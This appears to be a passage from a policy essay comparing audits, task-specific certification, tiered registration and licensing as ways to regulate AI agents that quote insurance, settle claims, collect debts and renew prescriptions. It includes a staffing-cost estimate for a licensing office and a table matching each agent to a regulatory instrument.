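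SB 813 doesn't require a company to have an AI system audited before deploying it in California. If someone sues over harm from the system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. An insurer sued over its AI agent could therefore use a good audit as evidence that it took care, but the audit wouldn't protect it if the customer proved that the agent was at fault.

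SB 813 lets the audited company pay the verification organization at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for passing, but a company that fails can still hire a different organization the next year. LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues for compulsory liability insurance instead, because insurers would risk their own capital on their assessments. Insurance would probably work well for prescribing errors that lead to lawsuits, but it would do much less about wrongful denials that customers never challenge, since those cost the liability insurer nothing.

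The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes an earlier, more ambitious version of the bill, in which a seven-member commission would have written two standards, one for minimum compliance with state law and one for systems that substantially exceed it. Legislators removed the commission and both standards in August. BSA, a software trade group, welcomed the change but still called a state-specific framework premature. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both laws.

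Without a state standard, each verification organization proposes its own benchmarks when it applies. Two of them could approve the same claims agent after quite different tests, and buyers would find it hard to compare their certificates. The agency could reduce this problem through its criteria.

Audits may soon become mandatory. Another law Newsom signed in September requires independent child safety audits of companion chatbots, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). If California later required audits of claims agents, it would already have a registry of people allowed to conduct them.

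### Certification for one task at a time

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, propose a certificate with more legal force. They consider agents that use a person's own accounts, such as one that logs in to a shopping site to compare products and buy them. The customer is allowed to do all this by hand, so the question is whether the site should be able to refuse because the customer used software instead.

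Zhang and Xu model three ways to decide whether an AI agent may use a website. If the site decides, a developer might spend $1 million adapting an agent to the site, which could then block the agent or demand a share of the profits. Developers who expect this will invest too little. If the customer decides, developers will invest more, but they won't bear all the costs of fraud, overloaded servers or leaked data. In the third, the site can't refuse a certified agent merely for being automated, but it can still refuse an uncertified one.

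To be certified, an agent would have to keep its expected risk below a threshold. Zhang and Xu translate that into six requirements:

- It reads only the data it needs, and deletes data and credentials after the user withdraws permission.
- It respects the site's limits on how often it can send requests.
- It verifies that the user authorized it, stays within the user's own rights, and discloses that it is automated where that matters.
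- It keeps reliable logs of what it did and what the user confirmed.
- Its provider can detect attacks, suspend it and report incidents.
- Its provider accepts responsibility if it exceeds its authority.

Each certificate would cover a particular task, so permission to compare products wouldn't include permission to pay for them. Requirements would be stricter for actions that are irreversible, involve significant money, have legal consequences or could hurt third parties.

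In a simulation of AI-assisted shopping, certification cut the value lost through bad incentives to 9.6 percent, from 20.2 percent when the site decides whether to admit agents. It beat both other arrangements in 13 of 14 versions of the model. But Zhang and Xu chose the model's numbers to illustrate their argument and didn't estimate them from real markets. Almost all of the simulated benefit, $3.73 billion a year, came from more investment in agents, and only $0.05 billion came from lower risk. The simulation therefore supports certification mainly as a way to get useful agents onto sites that would rather exclude them.

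The six requirements would be a good start for any licensed agent, but none concerns accuracy. An agent could keep perfect logs, stay within every limit and still renew a blood thinner for someone who was bleeding. A state would also need to test how accurately the agent does its work.

Who certifies also matters more when a certificate limits someone's right to refuse. Zhang and Xu note that a site knows its own systems best but may want to exclude rivals, while a government may be too slow to keep up with the technology. They lean toward independent auditors under public oversight when the site competes with the agent's developer. They propose that a refusal require evidence and that the developer get a chance to fix the problem and appeal.

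### Registration in three tiers

Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, takes the registration of companies as a model for registering agents. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, describe the three tiers:

1. **Basic registration** gives the agent a unique identifier, so that a court or customer can refer to it.
2. **Standard registration** records the agent's function, the company responsible for it, what data it may use and how independently it acts. In return, the company gets legal protections.
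3. **Full registration** adds a surety bond, which the company posts through a program on a blockchain, and a contract for resolving disputes that both people and software can read.

Werbach expects these benefits to attract companies without a government mandate. The records would also help insurers set premiums, and affordable insurance would be another reason to register. Other businesses could check the register before dealing with an agent.

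The value of the legal protections depends on who pays for them. Suppose standard registration capped an insurer's liability for its agent's mistakes at $1 million. If the agent wrongly denied 400 claims of $5,000 each, registering would save the insurer $1 million, and each customer would get half of what they were owed. A lower insurance premium or quicker access to a bank's payment system would be a better reward, since neither would reduce the victims' compensation.

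Voluntary registration would also tend to attract careful operators, who lose little by appearing on a public list, and miss bad ones. Someone whom a court has banned from debt collection, for example, has a strong reason to stay off the list. If the purpose is to trace bad operators, registration has to be compulsory, as Arbel and colleagues also think it eventually should be.

Blycha and colleagues want registration to be a condition of deploying an agent. They point out that Werbach's bond and dispute process apply only after an agent has exceeded its registered function. Their own system would check each act beforehand against the agent's recorded authority. These checks, like the credentials that Arbel and colleagues propose, could enforce a spending limit but couldn't show that the agent's decisions were correct.

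Registration can keep users' identities private. A workshop proposal in AI Frontiers would give each agent an identifier that works like a license plate. A third-party registry would record who was responsible for the agent and withhold that from the businesses the agent dealt with. This suits a personal shopping agent better than a debt-collection agent, because a debtor needs to know which company is calling.

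### How many officials would a license need?

Suppose a state licenses 500 configurations. Each changes 12 times a year and comes up for renewal annually, and each review takes 40 hours of staff time. A full-time employee works 1,800 hours a year.

The office has 500 renewals to review, plus 600 changes if one change in ten is material, or 6,000 if every change counts as material.

| | One change in ten is material | Every change is material |
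|---|---|---|
| Reviews per year | 1,100 | 6,500 |
| Staff hours | 44,000 | 260,000 |
| Full-time staff | About 24 | About 144 |
| Cost at $120,000 per employee | $2.9 million | $17.3 million |
| Cost per licensed configuration | About $5,900 | About $34,700 |

The definition of a material change therefore affects the budget far more than small savings on each review. Even the smaller office would need people who understand both AI and the licensed occupation, and AI companies would compete to hire them.

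Delay is harder to fix with money. An agent that changes 12 times a year changes about every 30 days, while the ALEC draft gives officials 90 days to decide on a complete application. If officials had the same deadline for changes and used all of it, the operator would want to make three more changes by the time it heard about the first. If it had to wait for each answer before submitting the next change, one year's changes would take almost three years to approve. If only material changes needed approval, and one change in ten was material, each agent would need approval about once every ten months, which is manageable.

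Reviews also wouldn't arrive evenly. If 100 of the 500 agents used the same model and its developer released a material update, the office would receive 4,000 hours of work in one day, enough to occupy all 24 employees for nearly five weeks. The state could test the new model once on a shared set of cases and then check only what was different about each agent.

A register would need far fewer staff. If officials spent half an hour a year on each of the 500 agents' entries, the work would take 250 hours, or about seven weeks of one employee's time. Certification would move most of the work to private auditors. The state would still have to supervise them, and customers would pay the auditors' fees through higher prices.

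### Matching the instrument to the harm

A register helps people find the company responsible for a problem they have noticed. That may be enough if people notice the harm quickly and the company can fix it. If the harm is hidden but reversible, someone, such as an auditor, needs to look for it. A license makes the most sense when the harm is severe and irreversible, because identifying who caused it afterward does little to help.

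The table applies this to four agents. The companies running them would keep any licenses that they already need.

| Agent | How severe is the harm? | How visible is it? | Can the company reverse it? | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes insurance | Usually small, but large if the policy leaves out something important | A wrong price appears at purchase; missing coverage may appear only after a loss | Easily before a loss, seldom afterwards | Registration, with optional certification |
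| Settles claims | Moderate for a leak, severe for a destroyed home | Low, because customers may believe a wrongful denial | Usually, by reopening the claim and paying | Registration and compulsory audits of denials; a license for large claims |
| Collects debts | Moderate, including distress and payments that people don't owe | High, because the debtor receives the calls | Money yes, distress no | Compulsory registration and a bond that grows with the number of debtors |
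| Renews prescriptions | Possibly fatal | Low, because a stroke may seem to come from the patient's illness | Often not | A license, with supervised practice first |

The claims agent is the hardest to place. A license would screen out some bad agents before they denied any claims, but there is little evidence that licensing human adjusters reduces wrongful denials. An insurer can also repay a wrongly denied customer with interest. For ordinary claims, regular audits seem a better use of the money, as long as the regulator chooses the auditor or the cases. But for a family waiting to rebuild its house, a payment two years late may not make up for the harm, so agents that handle large claims should be licensed.

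For debt collection, registration works only if someone acts on complaints. The state should be able to search complaints by agent as well as by company, so that it notices when several companies use the same faulty agent. An exam would add little, because it can't correct a creditor's bad records.

The quoting agent could move into a stricter category without any change to its model. If it began telling customers which policy to buy and closing the sale, it would be doing a producer's work, and its mistakes could leave people without coverage for years. As in Zhang and Xu's proposal, permission for the easier task shouldn't extend to the harder one.

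Requiring licenses only for the most dangerous tasks would also make licensing affordable. If 100 of the 500 configurations needed a license and one change in ten was material, the office would have 220 reviews a year and could handle them with about five employees.
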